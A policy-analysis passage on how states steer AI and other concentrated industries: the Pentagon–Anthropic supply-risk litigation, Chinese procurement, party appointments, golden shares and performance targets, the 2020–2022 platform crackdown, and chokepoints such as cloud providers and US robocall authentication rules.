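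Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that the department was still negotiating a new contract the day after declaring the company a security threat. The department could choose any supplier, but it had no authority to make its contractors boycott one.

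On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for Anthropic's opinions. It thought the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

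The California case involved a statute that covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which fits a domestic company more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the Washington court used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

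The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. It was about two-thirds done by June, according to MeriTalk, and a government lawyer said it intended to finish by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). Other parts of the government still wanted the company's technology. The California court cited press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos in the spring, before the Commerce Department's export-control directive in June.

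The dispute mostly fits the prediction that a large firm with many private customers can refuse a government's terms. Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth at most $100 million a year. But the government has much more power over a leading developer through its contractors than through its own spending. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, mainly because other government contractors would have to stop using Claude. An injunction in March blocked most of the measures before anyone could test the company's forecast, but more than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

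The department also needed other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If the other leading laboratories had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies. A concentrated industry could therefore resist a government customer fairly easily, but only if its few companies acted together. In this case they were competing for the contract.

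Governments can use their purchasing power to weaken safeguards as easily as to strengthen them. In this case, the effect on other customers is probably small because developers can write one usage policy for the military and another for everyone else, as Anthropic had already done. For the same reason, safety conditions in government purchases often fail to make products safer for other customers.

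### Chinese state bodies as buyers

The Chinese state is a much larger part of its domestic AI market. Its ministries, cities, schools and public hospitals all buy AI systems, as do state-owned banks, power companies and telecom operators. The industry newsletter Zhineng Chaocanshu counted about 1,500 publicly announced contract awards for large language model projects in 2024. Most of the buyers were public bodies or state enterprises. The contracts with a published price totaled about 6.5 billion yuan ($900 million), so the average contract was worth only a few million yuan, and no single buyer could dictate how developers trained their models.

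These buyers also follow different rules. Government offices and public hospitals buy under the Government Procurement Law, while state enterprises mostly run their own tenders under a separate bidding law. Each buyer writes its own technical requirements. A typical tender requires a system that runs on the buyer's own servers, works with Chinese chips and operating systems, and meets the national cybersecurity grade for the buyer's type of network. Many also require a model that has completed filing with the Cyberspace Administration. Buyers then choose the winner by scoring bids on accuracy, speed, previous projects and price.

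Tenders therefore require safety testing mainly by asking for a filing number. Buyers who do this rely on the register's tests for prohibited content and inherit its gaps. Tenders do not routinely require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Adding them would be fairly simple if CAICT, which already runs voluntary tests for frontier risks, issued a certificate that buyers could ask for by name.

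China has used purchasing effectively for a different purpose. Since late 2023, government offices buying computers have had to consider an official list of processors and operating systems that have passed a security review. The list contains only Chinese products, and the rule has pushed many offices away from Intel, AMD and Microsoft. Compliance is easy to check because a product is either on the list or not. A list of AI models that had passed tests for dangerous abilities could work the same way, and it would reach state users that the public register does not cover.

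### DeepSeek in state offices and hospitals

In early 2025, Chinese state bodies adopted a new model before anyone could write conditions for its use. DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model on 20 January. By mid-February, Shenzhen's Longgang district had installed it on the government network, and the neighbouring Futian district had introduced 70 "digital employees" based on it to draft documents and sort residents' requests. All three national telecom operators offered R1 to customers. Chinese media reported that about 45 per cent of enterprises owned by the central government had deployed it by 21 February.

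Hospitals moved almost as quickly. That April, an article in the medical journal *JAMA* reported that at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models, some to help with diagnosis, and warned that adoption might be "too fast, too soon". The article raised concerns that the models could produce plausible but wrong answers and that hospitals might not secure them properly. In February, Hunan province had already reminded online hospitals that they could not let AI write prescriptions automatically.

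DeepSeek released its model's parameters for free, so a government office could use the model without a contract with the company. The office could download the model or pay a local integrator for a server with it installed. Any conditions in the contract with the integrator applied only to the integrator, which could secure the server but had no control over how DeepSeek trained or tested the model. An office that used the system only internally also did not have to file it with the Cyberspace Administration.

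Some of the new installations were insecure. In March 2025 the security company Qi An Xin examined servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models, and found that nearly 90 per cent of the active ones were open to anyone on the internet. Many belonged to private users, so the figure is weak evidence about state offices. In the same month, a national cybersecurity centre publicly warned about the program's default settings.

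In October 2025, about eight months after the rush, the Cyberspace Administration and the main planning agency issued national guidance telling government offices to use language models only as assistants to human officials and to keep state secrets out of them. Under the guidance, county offices should generally share models run by higher levels of government instead of installing their own. Sharing reduces the number of separate buyers, which should make later purchasing conditions easier to enforce. But the guidance cannot change how DeepSeek tested the models that offices had already installed.

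### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has more experience using public money to force equipment out of telephone networks. American officials had long feared that the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE could help Beijing spy on calls or disrupt them. Both companies denied this. The large carriers were easy to influence. In 2010, Sprint rejected bids from both companies for a multibillion-dollar upgrade after the commerce secretary called its chief executive. In 2013, Sprint and its new Japanese owner, SoftBank, gave the government a say over their equipment purchases to win approval for their merger. AT&T and Verizon had also kept the two manufacturers out of their core networks. With only about four national carriers to persuade, officials got most of what they wanted through private pressure, at almost no public cost.

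Small rural carriers had continued to buy from Huawei and ZTE because the equipment was good and much cheaper. Congress responded in 2018 with two purchasing rules. The first stopped federal agencies from buying the equipment. The second, in force from August 2020, stopped them from contracting with any company that used it substantially, even if that use was unconnected with government work. A supplier could not comply by running one network without the equipment for federal customers and a cheaper one with it for everyone else.

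Many rural carriers had few federal contracts to lose, but they depended on federal subsidies for serving remote areas. In November 2019 the FCC, the telecoms regulator, barred carriers from spending those subsidies on equipment from companies it considered security threats, and in June 2020 it formally designated Huawei and ZTE as such threats. The carriers still could not afford to replace the equipment they already had, so Congress created a reimbursement programme, usually called "rip and replace", and gave it $1.9 billion in December 2020.

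The funding fell far short of the cost of replacement. Carriers estimated in 2020 that the work would cost about $1.8 billion. In July 2022 the FCC approved 126 applications and put the full cost at $4.98 billion, which was $3.08 billion more than it had available. The FCC could pay each carrier only about 40 per cent of its approved costs. Some carriers delayed the work, and others warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the rest of the money in December 2024, four and a half years after the FCC designated the two manufacturers. Many carriers were still removing equipment in 2025.

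| | National carriers | Rural carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About four | 126 approved applications |
| Main pressure | Private warnings and merger conditions | Loss of subsidies, then a legal duty to remove equipment |
| Public cost | Almost none | $4.98 billion |
| Time | Mostly settled by 2013 | Unfinished five years after the 2020 designation |

The informal approach reached the national carriers, and through them almost all American mobile customers, but it was much less effective against a weakest-link risk. Some of the rural towers stood near military bases, including nuclear missile sites in the Great Plains, and CNN reported in 2022 that the FBI believed Huawei equipment there could intercept or disrupt military communications.

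Replacing an AI model should usually be easier than replacing a telephone network, because no one has to replace equipment on towers. The Defense Department expected to remove Claude from its systems in about seven months, even though it had built Claude into classified work. Small organisations could still struggle if a government told them to stop using a free open-weight model, since they would have to pay for a substitute and test their software again. The FCC's experience suggests that the government should estimate that cost and provide the money before it sets a deadline.

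## Party oversight and state ownership in China

Buying AI gives the Chinese state influence only over its suppliers. The Communist Party has other ways to direct organisations, most of which need no new law. It chooses the people who run state bodies, keeps its own committees inside private companies, judges officials by numerical targets and runs campaigns against whole industries. State funds also buy small stakes with special rights.

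### Appointing the heads of state bodies

The party's Central Organization Department controls a list of about 3,500 senior posts. *State-Owned Enterprises and Elite Circulation in China* (Brødsgaard, 2013) reports that these include the party secretaries, presidents and board chairmen of the 53 largest state-owned enterprises. The department can dismiss these executives, send them to a competitor or give them a government job without the agreement of the company's board. The party also appoints the heads of 31 leading universities, including Tsinghua, which contributed to four of China's 30 notable AI models of 2025.

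Managers of state enterprises who want political promotion have a reason to obey the party. Brødsgaard and Beck found in *Big Business and Cadre Management in China* that a fifth of the country's governors and vice governors had held a top post at a large state enterprise. But the party learns little about what managers do from its power to appoint them. Brødsgaard also found that the big enterprises made many of their own business decisions and often behaved like "independent kingdoms".

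The party seems to use this power in ways that favour profit and connections. In *Personnel Power* (2021), Leutert and Vortherms followed the leaders of the 53 enterprises from 2003 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to keep their posts if their companies performed well or if they had personal ties to the officials who evaluated them. A manager who met the profit target but neglected safety tests would therefore probably be secure, unless the party made safety part of the evaluation.

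Most of China's leading model developers are private, so the Communist Party's Organization Department does not choose their managers. It has more influence over cloud infrastructure, because the state telecom operators are also major cloud providers.

### The telecom exchange of 2004

In 2004 the party used its appointment power on state companies that were fighting a price war. The state owned China Mobile, China Unicom, China Telecom and China Netcom, so each price cut took revenue from one state company to benefit another. That June, the information ministry and the planning agency issued a notice on controlling telecom fees. *Between Owner and Regulator* (2009) explains that the ministry had limited power to enforce the notice because other party and state bodies had taken over much of its authority. The strongest of these bodies was the commission that supervises state assets.

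At the beginning of November, the party moved senior managers between China's telecom companies. Guo and Chen (2004), in *China Mobile to have new manager*, reported that Wang Jianzhou, the head of Unicom, would run China Mobile, and that Wang Xiaochu of China Mobile would run China Telecom. Chang Xiaobing of China Telecom became Unicom's president and party secretary. Analysts quoted by Hedgeweek considered party secretary the more important post.

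The National's *Big numbers in mobile expansion especially in China* describes an overnight swap of chief executives among three Chinese telecom companies. This slightly overstates the change. A table of the companies' leaders in Li's *China's Telecom Industry on the Move* shows that only Wang Jianzhou was already running a whole group. The other two were deputies, although Wang Xiaochu had also headed China Mobile's listed subsidiary in Hong Kong. The outside shareholders of all three companies still had no say in the change.

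Goldman Sachs thought the purpose was to curb "irrational" competition and protect the industry's profits. This could work, because a manager who may be running the rival company next year has less reason to ruin it. But it did not keep prices up. In February 2008 the state news agency Xinhua reported that telecom fees had fallen 53 per cent in five years, partly because regulators had ordered cuts.

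Such moves have since become routine. The Star's *Ringing in the changes at China’s telcos* (2015) reports that the party swapped the operators' heads again in 2015, and Caixin Global's *China Telecom Chairman Resigns to Take Reins at China Mobile* (2019) reports that China Telecom's chairman left to run China Mobile in 2019. If state enterprises were leading a reckless race in AI, the party could try swapping their heads too. It has no equivalent power over DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are run by their founders.

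### Party committees inside companies

Party rules call for a party organisation in any company that employs at least three party members, and China's Company Law requires the company to support that organisation's activities. In a state enterprise, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that this arrangement can secure compliance and keep managers in touch with higher officials, but is unlikely to make the enterprises more efficient.

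A party committee in a private company has much less power than one in a state-owned company. It can explain party policy, recruit members and encourage the company to obey the law, but it has no formal right to overrule the owner. Its members are employees, and its secretary is often a senior manager or the founder. This gives the party a contact who knows the company well, but whose salary the company pays. There is no well-documented case of a party committee making a private AI developer test or withhold a model.

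Most small private companies probably don't have these committees. At the end of 2017 the party reported organisations in 1.88 million private companies, which it said was 73 per cent of the total. But China had about 27 million registered private companies at the time, so the percentage must exclude most small ones. A start-up with a dozen engineers can train or modify a capable model, and it may well have no party organisation.

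### Golden shares

A golden share is a small stake that comes with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. The Chinese government first used golden shares to supervise media companies, and by 2021 it was extending them to firms with a lot of data, such as the truck-hailing platform Manbang, according to The China Project's *China may be taking influential stakes in more U.S.-listed companies* (2021). The stake is usually about 1 per cent. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least that much, plus a board seat and the right to review content.

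Two of these stakes are in subsidiaries of companies that now build leading AI models. In April 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and one of its three board seats, according to Sayari (2026), a company that analyses corporate records. In January 2023 a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. According to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), the purpose was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The subsidiary also appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

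A director can ask questions and read the board's papers, and so gets better information than a regulator gets from a form. But each director sits on the board of one subsidiary, and the group may train its AI models in another. The contracts are also mostly secret, so although outsiders know that the state wanted to review videos and news, they do not know whether any of these directors could ask for safety test results.

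The state has much more money in AI companies than these small stakes suggest. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how public funds have changed the way technology companies are financed. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital in China's private-equity market in 2022, up from 79 per cent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* (2026).

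DeepSeek is the most important example. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026, its first money from outside investors, at a valuation of over $50 billion. According to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), the new money equalled about 15 per cent of that valuation, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control of the company. *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also joined a larger round of nearly $16 billion.

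DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, but its founder still decides what it builds, and nobody has published any safety conditions attached to the state's investment. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that central and local governments both wanted shares in start-ups, but that start-ups planning to expand abroad often resisted because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

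### Targets for energy

The party can reach private companies indirectly through the officials who govern the places where those companies operate. The central government sets a national target and divides it among the provinces, which divide it among cities and companies. Some targets carry a veto, so an official who misses one cannot be promoted that year, regardless of other results. This system covers every local government in the country and can include targets for anything officials can measure, but it is weakened by the fact that officials usually measure their own results.

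In 2006 the planning agency used the system to save energy at the 1,008 largest industrial energy users, each of which had consumed the equivalent of at least 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. They included state-owned and private steelworks, power stations, refineries and cement plants. Together they used 33 per cent of the country's energy and 47 per cent of industry's. Each company signed a contract with its local government, appointed energy managers and reported its consumption regularly. The goal was to save the equivalent of 100 million tonnes of coal by 2010, and officials reported savings of about 150 million tonnes.

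The programme shows how much concentration can help. About a thousand contracts covered a third of the country's energy use. When the government expanded the programme in 2011 to cover about 60 per cent, it had to include some 16,000 organisations.

The reported savings are less convincing than the coverage. The figures came mostly from the companies, and officials had set the targets quickly, without first studying what each plant could achieve. A company could also report savings while using more energy. For example, if a steel mill cuts its energy use from 0.70 to 0.66 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel and raises output from 1 million to 1.5 million tonnes, its consumption rises from 700,000 to 990,000 tonnes of coal, but the formula gives a saving of 60,000 tonnes (0.04 × 1.5 million). The formula is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it also counts improvements that the mill would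 have made without a contract.

*The Challenge of Reducing Energy Consumption of the Top-1000 Largest Industrial Enterprises in China* (Price, Wang and Yun, 2010) estimated from early results that the programme could supply between 10 and 25 per cent of the savings needed for the national efficiency goal. *Regulating Conglomerates in China* (Chen, Suárez Serrato and colleagues, 2021) compared companies in the programme with similar ones outside it. It found that the regulated companies mainly cut output instead of becoming more efficient, and moved production to sister companies that the programme did not cover. These transfers accounted for about 40 per cent of the regulated companies' lost output.

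A large AI group could do much the same by moving a risky project to an affiliate that the rules don't cover. Officials would find this harder to notice than a new steel mill.

The energy targets changed local governments' behaviour as the deadline approached. In autumn 2010 some of them cut off electricity to factories to meet their targets, and one county in Hebei also cut it off to homes and traffic lights. These cuts saved energy, but in a way the central government had not intended.

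### Ceilings on accidental deaths

A programme to reduce accidental deaths gives clearer evidence of manipulated figures. From 2004 the central government gave each province a yearly ceiling on deaths in several categories, such as road accidents and fires. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that each province reported with its ceiling.

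Officials can make roads and factories safer but cannot control the exact number of accidents, and the method relies on this. Suppose a province takes enough care to average 100 deaths a year, and its ceiling is also 100. If accidents happen independently, the province has about a 20 per cent chance of finishing the year with 96 to 100 deaths and about a 19 per cent chance of finishing with 101 to 105. Over many provinces and years, honestly reported totals should therefore fall just above the ceiling about as often as just below it.

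In the reported figures, Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with many results just under it and few just over. Officials most likely left out or reclassified some deaths when the total came close to the limit. They could also have prevented deaths by closing mines or roads in December, but such measures would be unlikely to produce so precise a result in every category.

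The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which Fisman and Wang take as a sign that incentives at different levels of government strengthen one another. But that comparison uses the same official figures, so some of the further fall could reflect more concealment. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such a scheme to imagine being the inspector and ask how they could improve the numbers without improving safety.

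Manipulated figures also distort promotions. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but performance on a measure they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The central government apparently wanted to reward ability and underestimated how hard the reports were to check.

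The party's commands therefore work best when its leaders can see the result for themselves, as they could when they replaced the head of China Mobile, and worst when they rely on figures from the people they are commanding. It would be easy to check whether developers had obeyed an order to submit every new AI model to a state laboratory before release. But if the party ordered them to keep dangerous incidents below a certain number, developers and local officials would have a reason to stop recording them.

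### The platform campaign of 2020 to 2022

The party can also direct many agencies to act against one industry at once. For most of the 2010s, Chinese officials let the big internet companies grow with little interference. In late October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, the payments and lending company he controlled. That December, the party's leaders called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital".

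| Date | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Ant | Share sale of about $34 billion halted two days before trading |
| 10 April 2021 | Alibaba | Fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites |
| 13 April 2021 | 34 platforms | Summons by three agencies, with a month to correct violations |
| 4 July 2021 | Didi | Removal of its ride-hailing app from app stores, days after its New York listing |
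| 8 October 2021 | Meituan | Fine of 3.4 billion yuan ($530 million) for similar conduct to Alibaba's |
| 21 July 2022 | Didi | Fine of 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data and security laws |
| 7 July 2023 | Ant | Fine of 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million), which largely closed the campaign |

In April 2021, China's market regulator, the Cyberspace Administration and the tax authority summoned Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and most of the other large consumer platforms and told them to examine their own conduct. The market regulator then published the companies' promises to obey the law. The meeting resembled the one that produced the White House accord of 2026, but it took place three days after Alibaba had received a record fine.

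The campaign also gave the state a good deal of information. Investigators could demand internal documents, and each platform had to report its own violations. But this information covered past conduct, and the state received less of it after the investigations ended.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why such enforcement swings between lax and harsh. The top leaders have great power but depend on lower officials for information. While the leaders favour an industry, agencies hesitate to challenge its companies, which employ many people and have allies in government, so problems build up. When the leaders signal their displeasure, every agency wants to show loyalty and extend its own authority. The agencies then overreach, and companies have little hope of stopping them in court. The leaders learn the extent of the overreach mainly from economic damage,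 and then order the agencies to ease off.

The events fit this account well. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and in March 2022 the vice premier in charge of the economy promised to finish the campaign soon and make policy more predictable. But Zhang developed the account largely from this episode, so the fit is not an independent test of it. Some of the measures also had ordinary regulatory reasons. Ant kept on its own books only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted.

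The campaign partly contradicts the prediction that precise orders work better than vague ones. The phrase "disorderly expansion of capital" was vague, but it led to some of the harshest enforcement the industry had seen. Before the slogan and the fines, however, companies felt able to ignore hints. Didi went ahead with its listing even though officials had reportedly suggested delaying it. Vague orders seem to work when the leaders are clearly serious, but the people carrying them out may then go much further than the leaders want.

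The state kept its influence after the campaign ended. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes a shift from fines to golden shares, which let officials monitor a company continuously without repeatedly frightening investors.

The long lax phase in Zhang's account is the worrying part for AI safety. An accident could end it quickly, and officials could then stop several large developers within days, but a weakest-link harm may already be irreversible by then. Also, just 34 companies accounted for most of the platform industry. A similar campaign in AI would easily reach Alibaba and DeepSeek but could miss a small team that modifies an open-weight model.

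### Political content

The party's control over AI has been strongest in political speech. The law requires public chatbots to pass content tests run by the Cyberspace Administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the agency's head is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

Outsiders can check the results by questioning the models. In 2025 the China Media Project, a research group, asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. In sample test questions linked to the official standard, such efforts count as a threat to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and answered that the government protects the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added praise for the government's work, so control was incomplete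 even on this topic.

These controls also affect Chinese models used abroad. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, cites a chatbot for Ugandan languages adapted from an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some foreign companies have tried to remove the political bias from DeepSeek's models, not always successfully.

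Content control has succeeded partly because it suits the party's methods. Party leaders consistently care about it, and local officials lose their jobs over failures. Companies cannot hide a failure by leaving it out of a report, because anyone at the Cyberspace Administration can type a forbidden question and read the answer.

### Misuse and loss of control

There is much less evidence that the party has made developers test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. A Central Committee decision of July 2024 did call for a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed ways to monitor AI's risks, give early warning of them and respond to emergencies. Neither instruction named a test, a deadline or a responsible official. If the reasoning in Lieberthal's study holds, lower officials are unlikely to treat such instructions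 as policy.

Graylin and colleagues give two rather different accounts of the situation in July 2026. Graylin spoke to developers and people close to the regulators, and found that officials still understood safety mainly as control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, and they treated safety as a matter of obeying rules they already found burdensome. Several argued that American limits on chip exports made matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

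Triolo, by contrast, saw a major change since the previous year's conference. Xi had spoken about keeping AI safe and controllable, and a group of laboratories, universities and standards bodies had become much better at evaluating advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was the strongest of them technically, because it trains large models itself.

The two accounts are compatible, since one is mostly about what developers do and the other about what specialists can do. They also agree on the main gap. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would affect the regulator's decision. The laboratory is also in an awkward position, as a state-supported developer that might have to judge its competitors.

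In the sum for reach, China's leaders could bring c close to 1 for the country's large developers whenever they chose, because they could summon those companies as they summoned the 34 platforms. The change in conduct, p, has so far been small for these risks, as far as outsiders can tell. The party might have given secret instructions, particularly to laboratories that work with the military. But the state would still need people able to check the laboratories' answers, and it has few of them outside the laboratories themselves.

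### Rival agencies and the pressure to grow

Several agencies could claim the job of supervising dangerous AI, but none clearly has it. The Cyberspace Administration controls online information and the register of AI services. The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, the planning agency directs investment in data centres, and the science ministry funds research. The police and the state security ministry have the expertise in cyberattacks, while the military runs its own programmes.

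Different members of China's top leadership supervise different parts of AI governance. Cai Qi, who is effectively Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the cyberspace system, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy. Asia Society argues that this division is deliberate because it lets agencies check one another and keeps any one official from controlling the whole field. The drawback is that the technical institutes that can test models lack authority, while the agencies with authority cannot evaluate the most advanced models. The United States has a similar gap, so it is not unique to one-party rule.

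Rivalry between agencies usually slows a new rule, since each agency can object to it. After a signal from top leaders, rivalry can instead speed up action, as in 2021, when agencies competed to punish the platforms. Neither situation is good for safety testing, which needs the same people to do careful work year after year.

Even an agency with a clear mandate can struggle to get information from companies. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023, tried to inventory the data that companies hold. According to Asia Society, the companies reportedly resisted because the data were valuable to them. They would have at least as much reason to resist an inventory of their unreleased models and failed safety tests.

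The party also wants AI to spread quickly, and has been much more precise about this goal. In August 2025 the central government called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Graylin reports that the party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A local official who attracts an AI company helps with the first three. Delaying the company's next model for more tests would put those gains at risk, and would help with stability only if the tests prevented an accident that the public would have noticed.

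## Chips, cloud services and app stores as points of control

A small team that modifies an open-weight model in China may have no party committee and may be unknown to officials. It still needs chips or rented computing power, and it usually needs an app store or a website to reach users. A government that cannot supervise every such team can instead impose rules on the few companies that supply them all.

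### What each intermediary can see and refuse

Akimitsu borrows two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to describe the power of whoever controls a point of control like these. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to deny access, and the "panopticon effect" is the ability to gather information from whatever passes through. AI intermediaries differ in how much of each power they have.

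| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Buyer, quantity and delivery address | Sales, support and later orders |
| Cloud provider | Customer, number of chips and hours of use; for models it hosts, each request | Computing time |
| App store | Developer, stated purpose of the app and any filing number | Listing and updates |
| Model-hosting site | Uploaded files, uploader's account and number of downloads | Further downloads |

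A chip maker learns little after the sale. It may know that a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips, but not who rents them or what they compute. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines knows the customer and the size of the job, but normally not which program is running.

A cloud provider learns much more when it hosts the model itself. According to *Beyond Training*, the large providers already measure how much text goes into and out of each request, because they charge for it. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Providers can also slow a customer's requests, suspend the account or close it.

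A model-hosting site can inspect a model before anyone downloads it, but has little control over copies after that. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, but people who already had copies kept them.

### Robocalls and the exemption for small providers

American regulators have tried this approach on robocalls, the automated calls that fraudsters use to reach millions of people. The callers are numerous, often abroad, and able to fake the number the recipient sees. But each call has to enter the American network through one of thousands of voice providers.

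Congress passed a law in 2019 that led the FCC to require caller authentication, known as STIR/SHAKEN. The provider where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. The top grade means the provider knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. The middle grade means it knows only the customer, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered the network. The provider at the other end checks the signature and can block the call or label it as suspicious. Investigators can also use the signature to identify which company let the call in.

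The deadline was 30 June 2021, but providers with 100,000 or fewer lines got two more years. The FCC reasoned that the equipment was expensive for them and that they served only a small percentage of subscribers, so the delay would do little harm.

This turned out to be the wrong measure of risk. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2021) cites figures from Transaction Network Services, a company that analyses calls. In 2018 the six largest carriers handled almost 75 per cent of all calls, but 87 per cent of problem calls started outside their networks. A rule that bound only those carriers would have covered about three-quarters of all calls but only about an eighth of problem calls. By the end of 2020, almost 95 per cent of high-risk calls started outside those networks.

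A fraudster needs only a few lines to make a very large number of calls. In January 2020 the Federal Trade Commission warned 19 providers about possible involvement in illegal robocalls. Of the five that had reported their line counts to the FCC, only one had more than 100,000 lines.

USTelecom, an association that includes the large carriers, suggested a better test in 2020: deny the extra time to any provider that made more than 500 calls a day on a single line or earned most of its revenue outside the mass market. The FCC saw merit in the idea but doubted it could define the cutoff well in the time available. It changed course the following year, and in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2022) it called small providers "a substantial part of the problem". It shortened the extension by a year for small providers without their own network facilities, which it considered the most likely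 source of illegal calls.

AI laws that exempt developers below a size threshold could repeat this mistake. Few AI developers resemble a provider with a hundred lines and a million calls, because training a leading model takes a lot of computation. But a small company that runs thousands of copies of someone else's model comes close.

### Striking providers off the register

The FCC also built a register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which each provider must certify that it has installed caller authentication where its network allows and file a plan for stopping illegal calls. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) reports that 105 filings, or 1.13 per cent, claimed one exemption, which implies the register held about 9,300 filings.

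*FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) explains that removing a company from the FCC's database effectively disconnects it from the American network, because providers may accept calls only from listed companies. The FCC does not have to find the company's equipment or collect a fine, because the company's business partners enforce the removal by refusing its calls.

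In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 of them, which it said had ignored repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal campaigns or failed to help investigators (FCC, 2025). On 25 August it removed over 1,200 more, none of which can return without its express approval (FCC, 2025). Other providers had two business days to stop taking their calls. According to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025), the two rounds removed about 13.7 per cent of the certifications on file.

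No AI regulator has removed that many developers from a market within a month. But the larger removal was based on deficient filings, not proven fraud, so some of the companies may have been careless or defunct.

### Whether illegal calls fell

Total robocall volume has improved little. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, though its count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell much more, from about 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 1.1 million in 2024. Some of that fall may be real, and some may reflect people giving up on complaining or fraudsters moving to text messages. The FCC gave no figures for illegal calls when it announced the 2025 removals.

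Blocking calls succeeded most clearly when officials knew exactly which providers to block. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers to stop carrying calls from eight small providers that it linked to a car-warranty fraud. The fraud had generated more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. RoboKiller, another call-blocking company, estimated by the end of 2022 that these calls had fallen by 99 per cent.

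Fraudsters adapted to the general rules. In 2021 the FCC was already asking whether the large carriers' preparations were driving illegal callers to smaller providers. Some callers now rent large batches of real numbers, so the signature is genuine even though the call is fraudulent. Others find a provider that signs without checking. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls the top grade, although the displayed number belonged to someone uninvolved. It paid $1 million to settle the case.

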